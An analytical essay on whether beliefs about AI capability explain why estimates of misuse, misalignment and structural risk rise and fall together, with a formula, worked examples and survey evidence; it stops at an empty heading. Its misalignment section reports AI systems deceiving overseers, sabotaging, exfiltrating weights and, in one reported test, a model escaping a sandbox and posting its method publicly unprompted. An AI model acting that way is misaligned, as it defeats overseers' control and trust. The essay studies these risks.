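# Do Beliefs About AI Capability Justify Uniformly High or Low Estimates of AI Risk?

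## Why AI risk estimates move together and what needs explaining

People who study artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will do serious harm. The best-known estimate, p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. Published values range from almost zero to near certainty. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at effectively zero. There is no agreed method for producing these figures. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, each one rests on personal judgement of how soon advanced systems will arrive, how hard it is to make them do what their developers intend, how well governance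 will cope, and what might go wrong.

A single p(doom) combines harms that come about in very different ways. When people estimate these harms separately, their estimates tend to be all high or all low. Critics see this as a sign of bias. Defenders answer that all these harms depend on how powerful AI becomes, so a single belief about that can reasonably push all the estimates in the same direction.

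### Three ways for AI to do harm

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups the harms largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Misuse risk is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. The paper's example is a system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure.

Misalignment risk is harm done by AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues imagine a system whose confident answers hold up when its human overseers check them, although the system "knows" the answers are wrong. They use "knows" loosely enough to cover even a bias built in by training, so the category includes many cases that involve no plotting.

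Structural risk is harm from competition, dependence or concentrated power, with no single agent at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave an early account of it and illustrated it with a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. An over-sensitive brake would have made the car look bad beside its competitors, and the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

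The Uber case shows the pressure well, but one engineer could have prevented that crash by turning the brake back on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a clearer example from nuclear deterrence. If AI made it much easier to track a rival's missiles and submarines, a state that feared for its ability to strike back would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its intentions were defensive and no AI system took part in the fighting. Changing any one official's behaviour would do little to reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

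Shah and colleagues also list a fourth area, mistakes, in which a system does harm without realising it, for instance by overloading a power line that needs repair. They expect ordinary safety engineering to keep severe harm from mistakes rare, and the debate over uniform estimates mostly doesn't concern this area.

### Uniform estimates and bundling

A person's estimates are uniform when their figures for several AI risks are all high, or all low, compared with other people's, even if the figures differ from one another. Someone who gives 3% to a misuse catastrophe, 2% to a misalignment catastrophe and 4% to a structural one has uniformly high estimates in a group where most people give each less than 1%, but uniformly low estimates in a group where most give each 30%.

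Bundling is the tendency for estimates of different AI risks to rise and fall together across a population, so no single person can display it. Some people will have uniform estimates by chance alone. If everyone in a group judged the three risks independently, one person in eight would be above the group's median on all three and one in eight would be below it on all three. A quarter of the group would then look uniform without any bundling. Only the excess over that quarter needs explaining, and one person's uniform estimates, taken alone, are weak evidence of anything.

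### The charge of bias and the common-cause defence

Critics of uniform estimates argue that AI risks have different causes. Misuse requires a malicious person, misalignment requires training that went wrong, and structural harm requires neither. The difficulty of making a pathogen has no bearing on whether a model will deceive its overseers, and neither fact settles whether rival states will rush. Some of the risks even seem to exclude each other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) hold that those two risks "stand in tension with one another". Critics conclude that someone who weighed each risk on its own evidence should rate some high and others low, and that uniform estimates more likely come from a general attitude to AI, whether dread or confidence. Philosophers have made a similar argument against people whose opinions on unrelated questions line up too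 neatly. The criticism applies equally to people who rate every risk high and people who rate every risk low.

Defenders can accept most of this but reject the claim that nothing important affects all three risks together. They say capability does, meaning how well AI systems can do the tasks people do. A more capable system is more useful to an attacker. It is also harder to supervise, and Shah and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as the gap between system and overseer widens. Competing firms and armies have more to gain by handing work over to it and more to lose by holding back. People therefore have a reason to raise all three estimates if they expect very capable AI soon, and to lower them if they expect little from the technology.

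Capability would then be a common cause, meaning a factor that affects two others and so makes them correlate, although neither affects the other. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise and fall together over the year because more people buy ice cream and go swimming in hot weather.

To hold a cause fixed is to compare only cases in which it has the same value. For example, we can look only at days that reached 30 degrees and ask whether those with higher ice cream sales also had more drownings. If heat alone explains the link, the link disappears. If some of it remains, something else affects both, perhaps school holidays, which fill the beaches at any temperature. The comparison can also reveal a link that the heat was hiding. If people stay out of the water while they queue for ice cream, then among equally hot days, those with the longest queues would have slightly fewer drownings,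 even though sales and drownings both still rise from winter to summer.

To study estimates of AI risk, a researcher needs to hold beliefs about capability fixed. They can compare people who expect the same capability, or ask everyone to assume the same stated level and estimate the risks from there.

A general attitude toward AI is also a common cause in this sense. Critics and defenders therefore agree that the estimates move together because of a common cause, but disagree about whether it is a general attitude or beliefs about capability. Both explanations fit the raw figures. Holding capability fixed would distinguish them, because a general dread of AI would still move all the estimates together, while differences in capability beliefs no longer could.

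Two camps that disagree sharply provide a little evidence for the defenders. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates steeply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject that picture and expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. In 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They agree that if "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, came into use within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. Much of their disagreement is over whether that will happen. The three writers on the *AI 2027* side gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it any time soon.

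This is the pattern to expect if capability beliefs drive the disagreement, but it comes from six people who did not estimate the probability of any harm, and "not normal" is a much weaker claim than "catastrophic". They also disagree about how hard AI will be to control. *AI 2027* predicts that control methods that do not rely on alignment will fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also describe each camp as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and readings of evidence reinforce one another in "a tight bundle". If they are right, a person's capability beliefs and general attitude may be hard to separate in practice.

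### Harms that occur together and estimates that move together

Two correlations get mixed up in this argument, though either can exist without the other. One is a correlation that a single person believes exists in the world, for example that misuse and misalignment disasters would tend to happen together. The other is a correlation across a population, in which people who rate misuse risk high also rate misalignment risk high.

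People's estimates of two AI risks can move together even if everyone thinks the two harms exclude each other. Suppose Anna and Ben both think that a misuse catastrophe and a misalignment catastrophe could never both happen, because whichever came first would rule out the other. Anna gives each a 20% chance and Ben gives each 1%, so their estimates of the two risks are perfectly correlated. Neither has made an error, because the only limit on the probabilities of mutually exclusive events is that they cannot add up to more than 100%. The incompatibility of some AI risks is therefore an objection to someone who gives each of them 60%, but not to Anna. Conversely, if everyone thought the two disasters would always arrive together and gave both 10%, there would be no bundling to explain, because nobody's estimates would differ from anyone else's.

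Shah and colleagues give a reason to believe in the first kind of correlation, between the harms themselves. They warn that their categories overlap, and describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who finds that story plausible thinks misalignment and misuse are likely to occur together, and has some reason to raise one estimate if the other is high, so the two correlations are related. But the charge of bias concerns the correlation across people. Field measured this kind too, and found that experts' beliefs cluster around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

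### What "how powerful AI becomes" can mean

The central phrase in the defence can mean either capability, which is what the systems can do, or deployment, which is how widely people use them and how much control people give them. A model might outperform every human chemist even if nobody uses it.

Narayanan and Kapoor rest much of their case on the gap between a new AI capability and its effects, which they say involves a long process of product-building, learning and institutional change. They argue that AI's risks arise when people deploy it. They add that "deployment is not diffusion" because a company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people at once, and most will ignore it. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

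Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate, which is why physicists do not run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. On this account, an AI system could be superb at science and have little power of its own. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that thousands of near-identical copies of one system, working together, could combine the physicist's understanding with the politician's social skill. The objection has force, but it concerns the power that capable systems would go on to acquire, so capability and power remain distinct.

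The distinction matters because the three risks depend on deployment to different degrees. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that their argument that AI will change the labour market slowly depends on how long organisations take to adopt it, whereas attackers don't have to wait for that. Misuse risk can therefore track capability closely, provided attackers can get hold of the systems, while structural risk requires firms, armies or governments to have come to rely on them. Misalignment risk falls somewhere in between, because a system could try to copy itself out of its developer's servers before any customer had used it, but could do far more damage from a position of trust.

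A person who expects rapid gains in capability but slow deployment could reasonably rate misuse high and structural harm low. The journalist Derek Thompson comes close to this position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He frames the debate as a single question, whether AI is normal, but his answer depends on the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he accepts that effects on jobs will come slowly but is much gloomier about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He is only one writer and gives no probabilities, but his case shows that believing in capable AI does not by itself raise every risk estimate.

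Beliefs about deployment could also make risk estimates move together. Two people may expect identical systems in 2035 and still differ on every risk because one of them thinks institutions will adopt those systems at once. The agreement in *Common Ground* covers strong AGI that is both "developed and deployed", so it does not distinguish the effect of development from that of deployment. Attributing the correlation to beliefs about capability requires separating them from beliefs about deployment.

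### The order of the checks

To check the defence, we first split each risk estimate, a person's overall probability of a harm, into two parts. The capability forecast consists of the probabilities the person gives to different levels of AI capability by a given date. The conditional risk is the probability of the harm if AI reaches a stated level. We then ask whether conditional risk rises with capability for misuse, misalignment and structural harm alike, since a common cause that lowered one of them would not produce uniform estimates. If it does, surveys of experts and forecasters can give some idea of how much capability beliefs contribute to risk estimates moving together. Temperament, social circles and the way surveys ask questions may also contribute, and a gloomy temperament could even affect the capability forecast. Finally, we hold capability fixed and look for negative links,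 like the ice cream queue, where whatever raises one risk lowers another. We start with misalignment and misuse, then look at the other pairs.

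## Split each estimate into a capability forecast and a conditional risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes p(doom), usually the probability of human extinction this century, from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction given that transformative AI arrives. It defines transformative AI as systems that could do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help.

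Suppose two people both put p(doom|TAI) at 20%, but one thinks transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving this century and the other thinks 90%. If we ignore extinction caused by weaker systems, their p(doom) figures are 2% and 18%. They agree about how dangerous transformative AI would be but disagree about how likely engineers are to build it this century. Someone who compared only their p(doom) figures would mistake this for a disagreement about the danger.

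### The formula

A split into "transformative" and "not transformative" is too coarse for most purposes. A researcher can instead divide the future into several capability levels, of which exactly one will turn out to be correct on a chosen date. Write w(c) for the probability that a person's capability forecast gives to level c, so that all the w(c) add up to 1, and rᵢ(c) for their conditional risk of harm i at that level. Their overall estimate of harm i is then

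Rᵢ = Σ w(c) × rᵢ(c)

where Σ means adding up over all the levels. The estimate is an average of the conditional risks, with more weight on the levels the person thinks more likely.

The formula is a rule of probability, so you can accept it without believing anything about AI. Defending uniform estimates requires two further claims, either of which could be false. The first is that conditional risk rises with capability for every harm, and the second is that people who disagree about the harms disagree mainly about w.

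Suppose that both claims are true, and call the levels slow, moderate and rapid progress. Everyone faces at least the risk that comes with slow progress. Getting as far as the moderate level adds some risk, and getting to the rapid level adds some more. We can therefore rewrite the sum as

Rᵢ = rᵢ(slow) + P(moderate or rapid) × [rᵢ(moderate) − rᵢ(slow)] + P(rapid) × [rᵢ(rapid) − rᵢ(moderate)]

If conditional risk rises with capability, both square brackets are positive, so anyone who becomes more confident that AI will get past the slow level, or that it will reach the rapid one, must raise Rᵢ. They must raise it for every harm, because the two probabilities outside the brackets are the same for each.

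### Two forecasters who disagree only about capability

For example, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all jobs of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days.

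The risk figures in the table are invented. Forecasters A and B accept the same conditional risks, shown in the first three columns of figures. A thinks slow progress is most likely and assigns the three levels probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. B expects rapid progress and assigns them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60.

| Catastrophe | Risk if slow | Risk if moderate | Risk if rapid | A's estimate | B's estimate | B ÷ A |
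|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1% | 3% | 8% | 1.85% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| Misalignment | 0.1% | 2% | 15% | 1.32% | 9.6% | 7.3 |
| Structural | 5% | 10% | 20% | 7.0% | 15.5% | 2.2 |

The sums, in percentages, are:

- A, misuse: 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.85
- A, misalignment: 0.70 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 15 = 0.07 + 0.50 + 0.75 = 1.32
- A, structural: 0.70 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.50 + 2.50 + 1.00 = 7.0
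- B, misuse: 0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.60 × 8 = 0.10 + 0.90 + 4.80 = 5.8
- B, misalignment: 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.60 × 15 = 0.01 + 0.60 + 9.00 = 9.6
- B, structural: 0.10 × 5 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.60 × 20 = 0.50 + 3.00 + 12.00 = 15.5

A and B agree on all nine conditional risks, but B's estimates are all higher than A's. Someone who saw only the estimates might well suspect that B has a general dread of AI.

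More than half of A's misalignment estimate comes from rapid progress, which A gives only a 1 in 20 chance. If A moved another five points of probability from slow to rapid progress, A's misalignment estimate would rise from 1.3% to 2.1%, while the structural estimate would rise only from 7.0% to 7.75%. Forecasts do seem to shift by that much. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, gave rapid progress a 10% chance. A separate panel answered the same question in February and early March 2026, and its median economist gave a 20% chance. The two groups contained different people, so changes over time may not explain the whole difference.

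But A and B are much further apart than most economists are from each other. The middle half of the economists in the main survey gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%, while B gives it 60%.

### What to expect if capability beliefs are the whole story

B's estimates are about 3, 7 and 2 times A's. A single multiplier for every risk would fit the explanation poorly, because how far an estimate moves depends on how steeply the conditional risk climbs with capability. Misalignment risk climbs most steeply in the example, so its estimate moves most. The ranking of the risks can also change. A thinks misuse is more likely than misalignment, and B thinks the reverse.

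A general dread of AI could also raise some estimates more than others, so uneven ratios don't prove that capability beliefs are responsible. That explanation would be more likely if the estimates that differ most between two people were those for which both people's conditional risks rise most steeply with capability.

The ratio between two people's estimates also has a limit, because each estimate is an average of the conditional risks and can't fall outside their range. If A and B share the conditional risks in the table, both of their structural estimates must be between 5% and 20%, whatever they believe about capability, so one can be at most four times the other. In general, when conditional risk rises with capability, the ratio can't exceed the conditional risk at the highest capability level divided by the conditional risk at the lowest. In the example, the limit is 8 for misuse,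 150 for misalignment and 4 for structural harm. Two people reach the limit only if one is certain of slow progress and the other is certain of rapid progress. If a risk is the same at every level, the limit is 1, so people who differ only about capability will give the same estimate.

So if B put the risk of structural catastrophe at 30% and A put it at 7%, the difference in their capability forecasts could not fully explain the gap. B would also have to think structural harm is more likely than A does at one or more levels of capability.

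A limit of 150 rules out little, but the two forecasts give a tighter one. B assigns 12 times A's probability to rapid progress, 1.2 times to moderate progress and one seventh to slow progress. Each term in any of B's sums is therefore at most 12 times the matching term in A's, so B's misalignment estimate can be at most 12 times A's. A researcher who knows both forecasts should use the smaller of the two limits.

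The limit based on conditional risks is very sensitive to small changes in the lowest of them when that risk is close to zero. If the misalignment risk under slow progress were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the limit would fall from 150 to 30, and few people could explain why they chose one risk figure over the other. The limit works better for a risk like structural harm, where even the lowest figure is substantial. Applying it to real groups also requires finding out what conditional risks their members accept.

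A and B disagree only about capability. If we ask them to assume rapid progress, both give risk estimates of 8%, 15% and 20%.

### Forecasts that cross

B is more confident than A that AI will get past the slow level, and also more confident that it will reach the rapid one. Not every pair of forecasts is ordered this way.

Suppose C expects steady progress and gives the three levels probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. D thinks AI research will probably stall but could break through, and gives them 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. With the same conditional risks as before, C's estimates are 3.3% for misuse, 3.1% for misalignment and 10.5% for structural harm. D's are 3.05%, 4.1% and 9.5%. D rates misalignment higher than C and the other two lower, even though both accept that every risk rises with capability.

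Capability beliefs therefore produce uniform estimates only when people can be ranked by how much they expect of AI. If many people disagree as C and D do, about whether progress will be steady or all-or-nothing, these disagreements should produce some mixed estimates as well as uniform ones.

### Harms that B expects to come together

Uncertainty about capability also makes B expect the harms themselves to go together. Assume that at any one level of capability, B thinks a misuse catastrophe would make a misalignment catastrophe neither more nor less likely. The probability that both happen is then

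0.10 × 1% × 0.1% + 0.30 × 3% × 2% + 0.60 × 8% × 15% ≈ 0.74%

If the two were independent overall, the probability of both would be 5.8% × 9.6%, or about 0.56%. B's estimate is about a third higher.

A misuse catastrophe would be evidence about capability. Most of B's misuse risk comes from rapid progress, so if B learned only that such a catastrophe had happened, B's probability of rapid progress would rise from 60% to 83%. B's misalignment estimate would rise with it, from 9.6% to 12.7%. A's misalignment estimate would rise proportionally more, from 1.3% to 4.1%, because A had been fairly confident that rapid progress would not happen.

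Someone who was certain of rapid progress would learn nothing about capability from either catastrophe, so they would treat the two as unrelated. They would still estimate all three risks as higher than A does. A person links the harms because they are uncertain about capability, whereas bundling comes from differences between people's forecasts.

The figure of 0.74% depends on the assumption of independence at each level, but A's and B's overall estimates do not.

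### Which questions to ask, and in what order

People rarely have a table of conditional risks ready, so an interviewer has to draw one out. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Conditional Trees*. They held hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three forecasters with excellent track records, to find the events that would most change people's minds about human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Their procedure is a good starting point, though it needs some changes for this purpose.

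The interviewer first defines each harm and gives a date. McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. Misuse, misalignment and structural harm need thresholds and clear boundaries between them. For instance, if a misaligned system recruits a criminal, the interviewer must decide in advance whether the resulting deaths count as misuse, misalignment or both.

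The next step is to ask for an overall estimate of each harm, before anyone mentions levels of capability. This is the estimate to be split into a capability forecast and a conditional risk, and people who have just worked through a set of scenarios may adjust it to fit them. McCaslin and colleagues also asked for the overall estimate at the start. Many of their interviewees had thought a good deal about extinction from AI but hesitated to give a precise number.

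The interviewer then describes the capability levels and asks for probabilities that add up to 100%. Karger and colleagues asked people to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario that best matched the world, and to give the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. This wording gives the question a checkable answer, but respondents have to forecast how the experts will vote as well as what AI will be able to do.

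The same question included the average answers from an earlier expert panel, which were about 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. Some respondents may have shifted their own answers towards those figures. An interviewer who wants to measure how much people's capability forecasts differ should not show them other people's answers.

Then the interviewer asks for the conditional risks, one level at a time. The wording should place the person inside the scenario, as in "It is the end of 2030, and AI can do these things. How likely is a misuse catastrophe by the chosen date?" McCaslin and colleagues let each interviewee name events that would change their estimate, as long as each event had at least a 10% chance of happening, and then asked for the extinction risk if it happened. That was a sensible way to find informative events, but many of them were not levels of capability.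 Eight forecasters rated the questions, and the one they found most informative on average was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. Learning that this had happened ought to change anyone's estimate, but it is already a harm, so it can't help to separate beliefs about capability from beliefs about risk.

Last, the interviewer puts the answers into the formula and compares the result with the overall estimate the person gave at the start. The two will often differ. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who begins with a 10% estimate, thinks about one related event, and finds that their answers imply 13%. This would happen if, for example, the event had a 40% chance and the risk were 25% with it and 5% without it. Molly considers such a gap useful because it suggests that the original estimate did not properly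 account for the event. The interviewer should show the person both figures, let them revise whichever answer they trust least, and keep a record of the original answers.

Karger and colleagues ran several checks of this kind and contacted the experts whose answers failed, but didn't require them to change anything. They discarded answers only when a person's overall forecast lay outside the range of that person's conditional forecasts. For example, someone whose conditional risks are 1%, 3% and 8% can't consistently give an overall estimate of 10%. The error is common. The researchers invited economists, but not the public, to correct their answers. After the check, 261 of the 401 members of the public who forecast economic growth remained, compared with 64 of 69 economists.

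Once two people have split their estimates this way, a researcher can replace one person's capability forecast with the other's and see how much of the gap closes. Invented figures for economic growth from Karger and colleagues can serve as an example. An optimist gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise, which makes 4.4% overall. A sceptic gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%, which makes 2.76%. If the sceptic adopted the optimist's capability forecast, the sceptic's figure would rise to 3.84%, closing about two thirds of the gap. If the optimist adopted the sceptic's, the optimist's figure would fall to 2.6%, slightly more than closing the gap. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher should report both rather than a single share.

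### Common mistakes

The scenarios are often too vague. McCaslin and colleagues give "major progress in interpretability by 2030" as a prompt that nobody could settle, because people would argue about what counts as major. If two people imagine different systems when they hear "rapid progress", they will give different conditional risks, and their disagreement about capability will look like a disagreement about danger.

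Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mainly about the effects of capable AI and much less about how fast it would arrive. They accept that the design of their scenarios may have affected this result. Each scenario combined research, programming, creative work and robotics. Two people could also both expect AI to reach the rapid scenario, even if one expected it barely to do so and the other expected it to go far beyond. The researchers think the effect was small, because respondents' written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

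An interviewer could leave out robots, which matter less to AI risk than to the economy. A harder problem is that skill at biology may matter most for misuse, while the ability to pursue long plans unsupervised may matter most for misalignment. Someone who expected great progress in one and little in the other would need a separate forecast for each. That would weaken the argument for uniform estimates, which depends on using the same w in every sum.

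The choice of dates can also cause problems. McCaslin and colleagues first asked everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, found that these years didn't suit people who expected rapid progress, and let interviewees choose their own. That is fine for a single interview but makes it hard to compare people. A less obvious problem arises when the capability levels describe 2030 but the harm can happen at any time up to 2100. Someone who expects slow progress until 2030 and very rapid progress afterwards will give a high risk even under "slow", because they are thinking about 2045. Their conditional risks will be nearly the same at every capability level, so capability will seem to matter less to them than it does. The two dates should be close together, or the levels should describe the most capable AI that exists at any time before the harm's deadline.

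Forecasters can easily mix assumptions about deployment into a capability forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society into three stages. A good question covers one stage at a time. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described "AI capabilities, not adoption", and that regulation, social norms or slow integration might stop people from using what AI could do.

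Beliefs about deployment belong in the conditional risk. Suppose B expects rapid progress but thinks banks and hospitals will be slow to adopt the new systems, and the 15% misalignment risk already allows for that. If B also lowers the probability of rapid progress for the same reason, giving the three levels probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, B counts slow adoption twice and the misalignment estimate falls from 9.6% to 3.65%. A researcher would also wrongly conclude that B had become more sceptical about what AI will be able to do.

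Some people copy their overall estimate into every scenario. Someone who has just said 5% may say 5% for slow, moderate and rapid progress alike, or 4%, 5% and 6%, because they feel they ought to be consistent. Their answers will pass the range check, and the formula will return about 5% whatever forecast they gave. Taken at face value, those answers would be evidence that capability has little to do with risk. One precaution is to ask for the conditional risks on a different day, without showing people their earlier answers. Another is to ask a random half of the respondents for conditional risks first and see whether their answers vary more between levels. It also helps to allow enough time. In one part of their study, McCaslin and colleagues allowed at most a minute per forecast, and they list this limit, along with very small probabilities and distant dates, among the reasons the task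 was unusually hard.

Even a careful conditional estimate doesn't measure the effect of capability alone. Karger and colleagues point out that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, governments probably won't have restricted it much and companies will probably have been racing each other. Someone who puts the risk at 15% in that world may be attributing it to the racing as much as to the capability. The formula still gives the right overall estimate, because it needs only the probability of harm in each world. But the defenders claim that capability is a cause of all the risks, so they have to explain how greater capability would itself make each harm more likely.

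## Check that each risk rises with capability

The defence of uniform estimates works only for harms whose conditional risk rises with capability. The worst of these harms have not happened, so most of the evidence consists of arguments about how they could happen and surveys of people's guesses.

### Misalignment

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes three mechanisms. One is a growing chance that a system is seriously misaligned, meaning it deceives its developers and works against them without their noticing or training the behaviour away. The author expects this chance to grow as systems get better at opaque reasoning, the thinking a model does inside its network without writing it out. A model that can work through a long plan this way could plan a deception that nobody can read. Developers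 are also likely to rely more on long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks with many steps, and the author thinks this makes serious misalignment more likely.

Capability also raises risk by leading people to trust AI more. People check most of what AI produces today and keep it away from high-stakes work, mainly because it isn't good enough to do that work alone. Once it is, companies will gain a lot by letting it run unsupervised on a huge scale, with access to more of their systems. A misaligned system would then have more opportunities to do harm.

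More capable systems could also do more with each opportunity. A system might quietly sabotage computer security or safety research while doing its assigned work, or it might escape its developer's control. To take over the world, it would still have to outcompete humanity, which is hard even if the developer is reckless.

The effects of these mechanisms multiply. If an advance in capability tripled the chance that a system is misaligned, tripled its opportunities and tripled its chance of success, the risk would grow 27-fold. Risk can't keep growing like that, because no probability can exceed 100%, but the multiplication makes a steep rise plausible.

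The Redwood author guesses that having AI that makes AI research three times as fast would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The guess rises to 5% for AI that makes research ten times as fast, and to 25% for AI just capable enough to do all the research without human help. The author calls these guesses very uncertain. They assume that the developer makes no special effort to deal with misalignment that isn't obvious, so anyone who expects precautions should lower all three.

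The claim that more capable systems are more likely to be misaligned is the least secure part of the argument, because whether it is true depends on how engineers make them capable. The author thinks the risk would be substantially lower if future models continued to write out their reasoning in readable text. Two people could therefore expect the same capability but disagree about misalignment because they expect different designs.

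The risk might rise even if alignment improves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, the company called it the best-aligned model it had released, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs in more remote places.

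Anthropic's reasons match Redwood's points about trust and ability. Users give a more capable model more freedom and watch it less closely. Its solutions are often hard for an ordinary user to follow, and it can cause more harm when it does something wrong. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions less often than earlier models, but that those actions tended to have more dramatic consequences. For example, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a closed-off test computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being told to.

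Anthropic saw the most severe incidents only in versions before the final one, and believes the model was trying to finish its task by bad means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic is judging its own product here and gives no probability. The update still bears on the defence, because it describes a model whose chance of misaligned behaviour seems to have fallen while the risk rose.

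### Misuse

Much of the same skill also helps people with bad intentions. In 2026, people warned that AI's hacking ability could be misused, and AI agents used that ability to break into systems without permission. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covered one such case, an OpenAI model's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

The most detailed estimates of how misuse risk changes with capability concern biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated how that probability would change in 13 scenarios, each with language models reaching a particular capability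 by early 2026.

The median expert estimated the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Several other capabilities raised the estimate by similar amounts, and the generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants thought AI would not reach that score on the virology test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched the virologists by April 2025. An expert who kept the 1.5% figure would now have to raise their overall estimate about fivefold, without changing their mind about how dangerous such a model is.

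A later survey suggests that forecasters were slow to do this. Some months after the o3 result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate was again 0.3%, even though this definition also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were not the same people as in the earlier survey, and some may not have heard about o3. Others may have doubted that a model with a good score on a written test would help anyone in a laboratory.

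A randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site gave the doubters some support. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% for the internet group and 5.2% for the AI group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

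Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters these results. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters then estimated the risk if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded and 1.3% if 50% succeeded.

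So forecasters expect misuse risk to rise with capability, but they tie the risk to what AI enables a novice to do in a laboratory, which written test scores don't reliably show. They expect about a four- or fivefold rise, compared with a hundredfold rise in Redwood's guesses for misalignment. The comparison is rough because Redwood's guesses leave out precautions and cover a much wider range of capability.

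The forecasters disagreed with one another far more than their answers changed between scenarios. A quarter of them put the original outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. If they all accepted conditional risks close to the median, disagreement about capability could explain only a small part of that gap.

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post, adds that misuse becomes dangerous at lower levels of capability than misalignment does. It argues that alignment becomes a problem mainly when people can no longer check a system's work, whereas people can put much weaker systems to harmful use. One reader replied that the early harms would have to be enormous to threaten humanity's survival. If both are right, people who disagree about whether AI will reach a moderate level of capability should differ mostly in their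 estimates of misuse risk, and people who disagree about the most extreme outcomes should differ mostly in their estimates of misalignment risk.

### A panel's answers for slow and rapid progress

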